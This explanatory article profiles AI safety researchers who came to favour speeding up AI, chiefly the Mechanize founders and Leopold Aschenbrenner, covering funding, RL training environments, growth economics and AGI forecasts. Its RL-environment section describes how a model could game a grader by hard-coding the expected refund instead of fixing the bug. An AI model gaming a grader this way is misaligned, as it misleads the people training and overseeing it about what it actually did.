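# AI safety researchers who came to favour accelerating or racing toward AGI

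## Who are these researchers, and what does turning to acceleration mean?

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Since 2024, several researchers who trained in the field, worked in it or received grants from it have publicly argued for building advanced AI faster, or for making sure the United States builds it before China. A few have founded companies or investment funds based on those views. Two cases have drawn most of the attention.

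Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 they left to start Mechanize, a company whose declared aim was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. By September 2026 Google had completed a deal to hire the company's talent, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

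Leopold Aschenbrenner spent about a year at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He then wrote *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how fast AI was advancing and what the United States stood to lose by falling behind, and started a hedge fund of the same name that managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September (BigGo Finance, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss*).

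### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, called it plausible that AI able to outperform people in nearly all intellectual domains would arrive within a decade or two. It thought such systems could bring enormous benefits, from faster scientific progress to a vast increase in world output, but it also feared misuse, accidents and drastic social change. People who want to reach AGI sooner therefore agree with safety funders on a good deal, including that the benefits could be very large.

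Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The usual method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. Goldman explains that this depends on people being able to judge what the model produces. Once a model writes programs or plans that no reviewer can follow, a high rating may mean only that the work looked good. OpenAI set up Aschenbrenner's team, Superalignment, to find a method that would still work for such models.

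An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. Many safety researchers would count a permanent AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of people and resources against human wishes, as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. The company Mechanize is a clear example. It builds RL environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic grader, and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. A laboratory puts its model into a simulated software job, such as adding a feature to a program or tracking down a bug. The grader scores the result, and the score becomes the reward signal that trains the model to do better. Mechanize doesn't train models itself, but its product is meant to make other companies' models more capable.

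Other cases are less clear. A test of how well a model does mathematics helps both safety researchers who want warning of dangerous abilities and engineers who want a target. Some funders deliberately support both kinds of work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, describes Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, as mostly interested in beneficial AI and in accelerating capabilities, with some safety research as well.

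### The world they came from

Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Aschenbrenner co-founded the movement's Columbia University chapter as a student. Effective altruists began working on AI risks well before most academics or governments did, and a small group of donors made it possible to work on those risks for a living.

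The biggest of those donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They give through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the total above $4 billion, spread over global health, animals, AI safety, the effective altruism community and other causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) says its AI safety grants began in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It argues that philanthropy has to fill a gap in safety funding because private firms will spend too little, since a company that advances capabilities gets its reward quickly and keeps it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people.

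Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its 2026 update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which counts somewhat differently, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at about $400 million and that of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million.

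The Long-Term Future Fund operated on a much smaller scale. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in 2026, or roughly $42,000 a grant. The money went to individuals, new projects and small organisations, often as their first funding. *Closing the LTFF*, in which the outgoing managers explain why they stopped, says the fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing safety work themselves and only a minority making grants. The list of grantees shows who received money, but little about what they believed five years later.

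The FTX Future Fund lasted a much shorter time. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, set it up to pay for the movement's priorities, including AI. Aschenbrenner worked there on a small team with William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it later emerged that the fund's money had in effect come from customers' accounts. Goldman found no evidence that anyone on the fund's staff knew.

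Forecasting organisations are also part of this world. Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events, including the date of AGI. Before their time at Epoch AI, Barnett was a data scientist at Metaculus and Besiroglu was its strategy and operations lead, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. People worried about AI have long paid for forecasts because it matters whether the thing they fear is five years away or fifty, but forecasters can do this work well without sharing that fear or having any opinion about safety.

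Finally, there are safety teams inside the laboratories. OpenAI's Superalignment team began in 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and dissolved in 2024 after both left. Its members had one of the most explicit safety jobs in the world, but they worked for a company whose main business was capabilities work. People often move between AI companies and the outside groups that fund or do safety work. Avital Balwit, who worked with Aschenbrenner at the FTX Future Fund, became chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Coefficient Giving hopes to encourage movement in the other direction by persuading staff at the leading AI companies to leave and found safety organisations.

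### Three positions that people run together

A safety researcher who turned to acceleration may have done any of at least three things, and the arguments for each differ. Critics often speak as though all these researchers had done the same thing.

Acceleration means acting or arguing to make advanced AI arrive sooner in order to get its benefits sooner. The Mechanize founders hold this position. They expect full automation of labour to cause explosive economic growth, which would bring much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. This reason would apply even if only one country were building AI.

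Wanting AGI soon is also different from expecting it soon. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that when Mechanize was new, Barnett thought it might take 10 to 20 years to automate every computer-based job, and Besiroglu and Erdil thought 20 to 30. Those are long forecasts by the field's standards. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may come within a few years, and it is responding by spending faster on making it safe.

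Racing means acting or arguing to reach advanced AI before a particular rival, so slowing the rival can help as much as speeding up. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 2030 and China in 2032. Strict security against model theft at American laboratories might delay the Americans by one year and the Chinese by four, extending the American lead from two years to five. That would help someone who wants the United States to win, but someone who wants cures and growth as early as possible would lose a year. This trade-off is close to Aschenbrenner's concerns. While still at OpenAI, he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft of its models and methods by foreign actors, a complaint that fits wanting one side to win better than it fits only wanting to go faster.

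The third position is holding a financial stake that pays off if AI advances. It requires no view about whether AI should advance. An investor can buy shares in chip makers and power companies because AGI looks likely, and still wish it were further away. Such stakes are common on the safety side too. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large share of OpenAI, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that it will give away about $250 million in 2026 for AI resilience, a category that includes model safety. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going towards making AI turn out well. If that is roughly right, the safety field's future budget depends on AI companies doing well.

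A researcher can also favour acceleration without joining a company that pursues it. Jaime Sevilla, co-founder and director of Epoch AI, wrote in April 2025 that on balance he supported faster development so that people could benefit earlier. He stayed at Epoch when three of his colleagues left for Mechanize.

In practice, these positions tend to go together. The Mechanize founders favoured acceleration and had a financial stake in it, since they owned a company that would profit from it. Aschenbrenner favoured racing and also had a financial stake. Welcome to the Jungle lists Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison as investors in Mechanize, and Goldman lists them as investors in Aschenbrenner's fund. Still, an argument that refutes one position may not refute another. Proof that a race with China makes everyone less safe would not refute the claim that earlier AGI would save lives,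 and neither bears on whether chip shares are underpriced.

### Who counts

A reasonable test is whether someone had a documented tie to AI safety, through funding, training or employment, and later took a public position or started a venture that favours faster AI development, whether by everyone or by one side in a race.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil meet both conditions through Epoch AI and Mechanize, and Aschenbrenner meets them through Superalignment and his essays. Sevilla also meets them, without having changed jobs. Friedman and Collison do not qualify through their investments in these ventures alone, because backing a former safety researcher is not a tie to safety work. Balwit does not qualify through a job at Anthropic alone, because many people join laboratories hoping to make them more careful, and a job title does not show whether someone joined for that reason.

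Carl Shulman is harder to classify. Shulman is a forecaster and governance researcher with deep ties to the safety field, and became director of research at Aschenbrenner's fund. That role is certainly a stake in AGI, but a stake alone is not enough on this test. The fund counts as a venture that favours speed only if buying shares in public companies speeds up AGI development, which is open to doubt.

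People dispute the condition about ties, though Epoch AI's ties are documented. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists a first award of $1,960,000 under the funder's focus area for potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later added $188,558 for investigations into different worldviews about AI and $6,922,565 for general support. Because of such grants, critics call the Mechanize founders "safety-funded", which accurately describes where the money came from. But the phrase also suggests that the founders shared the funder's worries, and the grants cannot establish that, because the focus area records the funder's purpose. Epoch AI supplied data and forecasts in return. Sevilla has said that its staff held a range of views and that he grew more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. Barnett openly disagreed with the standard case for worry while he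 still worked there.

The funder's later conduct also suggests that it had not been paying for agreement. In 2026, more than a year after the three had left to work on automating the economy, Coefficient Giving announced a further $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, describing it as a public source of truth on where AI is heading. Whether the recipients of the earlier money still had duties to its donors is a separate and more bitterly disputed question.

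A job on a safety team is stronger evidence of belonging to the safety world than a grant-funded salary, and founding an effective altruism chapter is stronger still, since nobody does that for the pay. By that measure, Aschenbrenner was much more clearly a member than the Mechanize founders. It is also less clear in his case that he gave up the safety world's central worry, because a person can believe that unaligned superintelligence would be a disaster and conclude that the United States should reach superintelligence first.

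## How did Epoch AI staff come to found Mechanize, and what became of it?

Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. Sevilla later said he had helped start it to get more evidence about AI and its risks. Epoch's researchers recorded how much computing power and data went into AI models, measured what the models could do, and used the trends to estimate how AI would develop.

Barnett and Besiroglu had both worked at the forecasting site Metaculus. Erdil was known for predicting that AGI would take a long time to arrive. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast with Barnett, Erdil recalls a November 2023 debate about AGI dates with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

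Epoch AI depended on donors. The three Open Philanthropy awards that began in 2022 total about $9.1 million. In February 2023 Epoch AI also asked effective altruists to fund its work through September 2025, and it was still advertising jobs to them in December 2024. Effective altruists therefore had some reason to think of it as one of their own organisations.

In an earlier podcast, Epoch AI leaders Sevilla, Besiroglu and Erdil placed the organisation somewhere between academia and the AI safety community. They thought academia had good models but didn't take AI seriously, while the safety community took AI seriously but lacked good models. Sevilla wanted Epoch AI's work to be useful to people whatever they believed. Both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* rely heavily on its research, and Sevilla disagrees with both.

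The staff also disagreed with one another about when AGI would arrive. In the podcast with Barnett, Erdil accepts that his estimate of the time left is about three times as long as Barnett's. Barnett thinks his own estimate is longer than that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, by about the same factor. So if Amodei expected AGI in three years, Barnett would expect it in about nine and Erdil in about 27.

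The founders' long forecasts fit quite well with their decision to start a company to automate everything. A business that gives models practice at office work makes more sense to someone who thinks models will need a great deal of practice, in one kind of work after another, than to someone who thinks more computing power alone will soon make them brilliant at every job.

### The FrontierMath dispute

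Epoch AI also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers that people use to compare AI models. In January 2025, three months before Mechanize launched, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's funding of one of them, a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath.

The funding mattered because OpenAI makes some of the models that FrontierMath measures, so it has an interest in the results. A developer that can also see the problems could train a model on them, and a high score would no longer show that the model can do unfamiliar mathematics. That is a reason to ask who had access and on what terms, but it isn't evidence that anyone cheated.

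A second worry is that a mathematics test is useful to developers as well as to safety researchers. Even if everyone behaves perfectly, contributing a problem may help developers more, whatever the contributor intended.

In the same month, Sevilla publicly called slowing down AI development a mistake. So even before three of its staff left, people could have known that Epoch AI wasn't campaigning for caution.

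### The launch

In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that would make "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" for the full automation of the economy. To show the size of the opportunity, they cited workers' total annual earnings of about $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

Those totals are a high estimate of the market, because if an AI system does a job for a tenth of the old salary, its maker can't collect the rest. Still, 1% of the American figure would be $180 billion a year, not counting the wider prosperity the founders hoped for.

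In their announcement, the founders said AI models fell short because they were unreliable, lost track of long tasks, struggled to act on their own and to work with images and other media, and couldn't carry out long plans without going off course. To fix this, the founders proposed building simulations of whole jobs, where models could practise and people could measure the results.

Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value would come from broad automation rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The phrase echoes Amodei, who has imagined a large population of brilliant AI systems making discoveries in every science. In that scenario, AI transforms research first and the rest of the economy follows. Barnett expected more of the gain to come from AI taking over ordinary work, such as bookkeeping, programming and customer service, task by task.

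The announcement angered many people in AI safety, who thought the company would speed up AI and objected that it had come out of an organisation that safety donors had funded. Epoch AI reposted the announcement and wished its former colleagues luck.

Mechanize describes software engineering as its current focus and the automation of all valuable work as its long-term goal. This focus fits a little awkwardly with Barnett's bet on the value of ordinary automation, because software engineering is also much of what AI researchers do. It is the skill most useful for producing geniuses in a data centre, since a model that gets better at it can help a laboratory build the next model.

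There was a good commercial reason to start there, which has to do with how the product works.

### How an RL environment works

The main difference between an RL environment and a benchmark is that an RL environment's score is used to train the model, not just to measure how good it is. People who can write a good test of AI therefore already know much of how to build an RL environment, and Epoch AI's staff had plenty of experience with testing.

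Debugging an application is one of the tasks that Mechanize gives as an example. In an invented case, a customer of an online shop buys a $50 coat and a $30 hat with a 10% voucher, pays $72, and then returns the hat. She should get back the $27 she paid for it, but a bug in the shop's program makes it refund $30.

An engineer first builds the simulated workplace. It is a sealed-off computer holding the shop's code, a database of made-up orders and the tools a programmer would normally use. The engineer then writes the task as a colleague might: "Some customers are getting refunds that are too large, please fix it." The engineer doesn't mention vouchers or where the fault is, because finding the cause is part of the job.

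The model types a command, the simulated computer returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. It might search the code for the word "refund", place a test order, find the extra $3, change a line and try again. Fixing a simple bug may take a dozen steps, and adding a feature to a large program may take hundreds.

When the model finishes, the grader runs the repaired program on orders the model has never seen. Some have vouchers, and in some the customer returns everything. The grader also checks that the rest of the shop still works. In the simplest scheme, the model scores 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

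The laboratory that bought the environment uses those scores for training. In one common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the average. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The laboratory repeats this over a great many tasks, hoping that the model learns to fix bugs in general and not only this one.

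If all 16 attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. As models improve, they solve more tasks every time, so laboratories have to keep buying or building environments with harder ones.

Graders can also reward cheating. Suppose the grader checked only the order for the coat and the hat. The model could add a line that refunds $27 on that order and leave the real fault alone. It would score 1, and training would make this kind of cheating more likely. Engineers guard against it by hiding the test orders, varying them and stopping the model from editing the tests, but they have to think of the trick before the model finds it.

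*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, one of the company's essays, makes an argument that favours its business of selling expensive tasks, but the argument may also be right. If a laboratory makes 500 attempts at a task and each uses $4 of computing, it spends $2,000 on computing. Buying a $100 task with a broken grader instead of a $1,000 task with a sound one would save $900 but waste that $2,000.

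Software suits this method because a computer can run a program and check the result within seconds. Much other work can't be checked this way. A grader can confirm that a contract contains the right clauses, but it can't easily tell whether the negotiator got a good deal or whether the other side will want to do business again. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the company's grading systems as meant for various kinds of business tasks. The method's spread beyond software depends largely on whether people can build trustworthy graders for such work, and Mechanize's success with programming is only weak evidence that they can.

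### The Game Boy test

In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, which tests how well AI agents handle a long programming job. The agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

The Game Boy Advance is a handheld games console that Nintendo released in 2001. An emulator is a program that lets another computer run the console's games by imitating its hardware. It has to read each instruction in a game and do exactly what the console's processor would do. It must also draw the screen about 60 times a second, produce the sound, respond to the buttons and keep all of this synchronized. A small mistake in how it handles one instruction may go unnoticed in one game but crash another.

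This makes the job a good test of the weaknesses the founders had listed a year earlier. The agent has to plan a large program, remember its decisions many hours later and find bugs whose causes are far from their effects. The job also has a clear standard of success, because a real console shows how each game should behave.

Mechanize argued that public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well AI can program in practice. That is plausible, since many of them check only short pieces of code, though Mechanize has an interest in saying so because it sells harder tasks. GBA Eval is also an imperfect guide to real work. Programmers have already published code for Game Boy Advance emulators, so a model may have seen solutions in its training data. The test also doesn't measure how well a model copes when customers change the requirements partway through.

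### The money and the Google deal

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to 智东西. The new investors would therefore have received only about 2% of the company. Founders who sell so small a share usually don't need much cash, either because their costs are low or because customers are already paying.

The backers included Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has given Besiroglu and Erdil a large audience. Mechanize also lists Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch as backers. Patel's roles as podcast host and investor are one of several overlaps between forecasting AI, publicising the forecasts and investing in AI.

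On 5 August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, three times its valuation four months earlier. Business Insider cited four people familiar with the talks, who warned that the details could change. Google and Mechanize declined to comment. 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026) relays the report at length.

Google wanted help with programming because it was struggling to match OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which had won large numbers of developers as customers. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* points out that Google would get less than it would in an acquisition. It would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Mechanize would continue to exist, still own the technology and be free to license it to others.

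Google's $1.5 billion also covered the licence, and Google wasn't hiring all 35 employees, so dividing the sum by 35 to get $43 million doesn't show how much Google valued each of them.

Google had made similar deals before. In 2024 it paid the chatbot company Character AI for a non-exclusive licence and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer. In July 2025 it agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a programming start-up, and hire its chief executive and several researchers, according to eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*. A company that hires people and licenses technology can avoid some of the antitrust scrutiny of a full takeover, but the people it hires may leave, as Shazeer had done by August 2026, when he was at OpenAI.

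Later in August, eWeek still reported no completed agreement. Business Insider reported the outcome in September. According to Sina's account of that story, Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had been at Google DeepMind since August. More than ten Mechanize engineers had also moved there. Guive Assadi had become chief executive of the remaining company, which expected to continue its other business.

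The companies did not disclose the final terms. Sina says the terms are public but gives only the $1.5 billion that the two sides were reportedly discussing in August. Google may have paid more or less.

Sina reports that the former Mechanize staff work mostly on mid-training, the stage between a model's initial training on an enormous collection of text and its final training to be useful, which uses methods such as reinforcement learning. In mid-training, the laboratory trains the model on carefully chosen material to strengthen particular skills. Within four years, Besiroglu had moved from measuring other people's models to selling the means of training them, and then to a laboratory that trains its own.

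Mechanize surely sped up AI progress somewhat, since its product had no other purpose, but it is hard to judge by how much. Google's interest is decent evidence that the work was useful, because Google could examine the technology and had alternatives. But laboratories also build RL environments themselves and can hire other engineers to do it, so the price of the deal doesn't show how much less Mechanize's customers would have achieved without it.

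### Barnett and Erdil after the deal

Sina says Mechanize has lost its founding team, but Besiroglu is the only founder it places at Google DeepMind. It does not say where Barnett and Erdil went.

Erdil has continued to argue about AI in public. On Patel's podcast in November 2026, he debated Kokotajlo again, three years after their first debate. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation was 2040.

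That is sooner than he used to expect. When Mechanize was new, he expected the automation of computer-based jobs alone to take until sometime between 2045 and 2055. Full automation presumably includes physical work as well, so his timeline may have shortened by more than the gap between the dates. He predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop, and robots would be able to fold laundry about as fast as a person.

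Patel had expected an argument and was surprised by how much the two agreed on. Both thought that even Erdil's lower probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also agreed that if making superintelligence go well requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Erdil had co-founded a company to bring about automation as soon as possible, but he was not calling for a national race.

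## What is the case for automating all work as fast as possible?

The Mechanize founders want automation soon because they expect it to make people enormously richer. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu from the month Mechanize launched, Erdil told Patel that people's lives would probably change more than they have since 1800.

The founders support this promise by claiming that automating labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, that most of the gain would come from automating ordinary jobs, and that somebody will automate labour eventually anyway. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

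### How automated labour could speed up growth

The world economy grows by about 3% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI that can do all human work could raise that to around 30%. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years instead of 23.

To see why they think so, it helps to have a production function, which is a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs. A simple one is:

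Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is technology and anything else that makes the inputs more productive. The exponents, which are rough figures that Erdil gave Patel, mean that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6% and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.3%. One can think of the missing 0.1 as land and other things that people can't make more of.

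Doubling the capital in this economy raises output by only 23%, because the same number of people now have to look after twice as many machines. Doubling it again raises output by another 23% but costs twice as much. Saving and investment alone can't keep an economy growing quickly, because they can pay for more factories but can't increase the number of workers.

If machines could do any job, the workforce could grow as fast as capital. Suppose capital grows by 34% in a year. With the same workforce, output rises by 9%. If firms also buy enough machine workers to expand the workforce by 34%, output rises by 30%, and the next year there are again enough workers for the new factories. The shortage of land would gradually slow growth, but a larger workforce also includes more researchers, and everyone can use their discoveries without using them up.

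Besiroglu used a rough calculation to show how fast machine workers might multiply. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, does very roughly as many calculations per second as the human brain and costs about $30,000. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it could do work that American employers pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year for. It would pay for itself in well under a year, and its owner could then buy another. From this, Besiroglu estimated that the economy would double about once a year.

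But the sum leaves out much of what a machine worker needs, including electricity, a building and usually something to work with. If an economy's ordinary capital is worth three times its yearly output, a reasonable round figure, then expanding that capital by 34% would use up a full year's output. Machine workers would help by getting more out of existing capital. With ten times as much labour, the formula gives about four times as much output from the same factories, so the 34% expansion would take about a quarter of output, excluding chips and the replacement of worn-out equipment. Growth of 30% therefore isn't absurd, but it would require extremely heavy saving, much cheaper machines or faster improvements in technology.

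China is the closest recent example. It grew by about 10% a year while it rapidly accumulated capital and adopted technology. Erdil pointed out that it did so without a huge increase in its workforce, which AI would provide.

Economic theory gives the founders some support. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, in many growth models the economy grows by 20% a year or more once machines can do every task. In some, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a good reason not to take the models too literally.

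### What could hold growth back

In the interview, Patel presented the two founders with several objections from the economist Tyler Cowen, including one about bottlenecks. When some industries become far more productive, their products get cheap and people spend more on whatever is still slow to produce. The slow industries then hold back the whole economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu agreed that this happens but wanted to know how much. That depends on how big the slow industries are, how easily people can substitute other things for their products, and where workers go after AI takes over their jobs.

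Suppose half of all workers do office work, half do physical work, and extra office work is useless without physical work to match. If AI automates all the office work and the office workers retrain for physical work, the amount of physical work doubles, and so does output. Spread over ten years, that is an extra 7% a year, even though the example assumes the worst possible bottlenecks. Erdil made the same point about software engineers who become physical workers.

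But the economy can do this only once. When everybody is doing physical work, growth slows again until robots can do that too. Growth stays explosive only if AI takes over nearly all work, including physical jobs such as plumbing.

Erdil and Besiroglu had already reviewed the arguments for and against in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Erdil told Patel that regulation seemed the strongest objection. Governments would have powerful economic and military reasons to allow AI, but he thought the world had shown a "surprising ability to coordinate" against certain technologies, such as human cloning. He did not think it unreasonable to put the chance that regulation would prevent explosive growth at 10% or even 20%.

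The calculation that suggests very fast growth also suggests that workers would earn very little. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs $6,000 a year plus electricity. Once such chips are plentiful, an employer has no reason to pay a person $50,000 a year to do what the chip can do.

Erdil expects wages to rise at first, because AI will do part of a person's job and make the rest more valuable. He expects them to fall later, but thinks that by then people will own a great deal of capital, and that even those who own none will be much better off than today. Besiroglu added that many Americans own houses and retirement accounts, which would gain enormously in value.

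The economic case is weakest on how the new wealth would be distributed. A great many people own neither a house nor shares, and Erdil didn't explain how any of it would reach them. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, Barnett answered that the loss of jobs matters less than a big increase in society's wealth. Mechanize has not offered a detailed plan for dealing with the losses, according to the same article. A society can become much richer on average while many of its members become poorer. Whether automation has that effect depends mostly on taxes, benefits and ownership, which the growth argument doesn't cover.

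### Ordinary jobs or geniuses in a data centre

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shares Amodei's view that much of AI's benefit will come through research. Erdil and Barnett argued against this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Epoch AI published while they still worked there. They noted that three of the five benefits Amodei describes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* are kinds of research.

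They gave two main reasons for disagreeing. First, research and development had accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in output per worker. Second, research is harder to automate than it looks, because besides reasoning, researchers have to run and keep track of long projects and work with images, instruments and other people. By the time AI can do all that, it can also do most other jobs. A company whose AI can replace biologists can presumably also replace accountants, who are far more numerous.

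In the interview, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Erdil's example was the light bulb, which relies on the simple fact that hot things glow. Thomas Edison still had to try many filaments, then build power plants and run cables to people's houses, because most houses had no electricity in 1880.

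Patel objected that the most obvious difference between 1750 and today is technology. This is a fair objection to the figure of one fifth, because much of what economists count as investment is spending on machines that researchers had to invent first. Money is also a narrow measure of what research is worth, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its sales.

The founders replied that an economy needs to expand everything at once, and that research is necessary but not enough. This seems right about the light bulb, and it also fits another of Cowen's examples. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although engineers have long known how to provide it.

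It's less clear that the argument separates Mechanize from the race to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the launch and the interview in *You Better Mechanize*. He strongly disagreed with many of the founders' arguments but called others excellent. A serious difficulty is that training AI for ordinary jobs also helps it do research. Erdil and Barnett said automated researchers would need to act on their own, handle images and other media, and stay coherent over long tasks. The founders listed almost exactly those abilities in their launch announcement as ones Mechanize would help to supply, so if they are right about what holds research back, their company is working to overcome it.

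What happens after that depends on computing power. Some forecasters expect a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving AI at an increasing rate with the same stock of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that research effort alone could do this, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. They pointed out that progress in AI software sped up when the supply of computing power grew faster, and that laboratories with many chips produce more of the important ideas than universities with few.

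Patel countered with a survey by Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how much they would achieve with a thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third as much as usual. If AI did 30 times as much research on the existing chips, each piece of research would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power and achieve a third as much, so progress would still be ten times as fast. Erdil replied that a researcher who imagines having fewer chips still benefits from everybody else's experiments, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has so little computing power. He is right that the evidence is poor, but that also means it can't reassure anyone very much.

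Patel then asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived as early as 2027, and Besiroglu conceded that the likelihood was "quite high". AGI that early would have to come mainly from better software, because there wouldn't have been time for an enormous increase in computing power. The founders' picture of slow, broad automation therefore depends on AGI being a long way off.

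### Have the forecasts held up?

In April 2025 Erdil expected AI that could do literally every remote job around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

They based these dates partly on how often AI had gained major abilities as computing grew. Over the previous decade, developers had increased the computing used to train the largest models by about nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI had gained roughly one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought there might be room for only three or four more tenfold increases before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would lead to one more major ability. He suggested that AI might still lack three: coherence over long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of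 images and other media.

This was a sensible approach, but nobody knows how many major abilities there are or whether each takes as many resources to develop as the last. Developers also made good progress in the year and a half after the interview.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. When Patel interviewed the founders, he said time horizons were doubling every seven months. Erdil objected that METR's tasks were compact and had clear scores, unlike most real research.

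Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold if they double every seven months. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

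Models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, so Erdil's objection has some merit. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the founders' view. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In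 2025 Erdil doubted that AI was speeding up research much.

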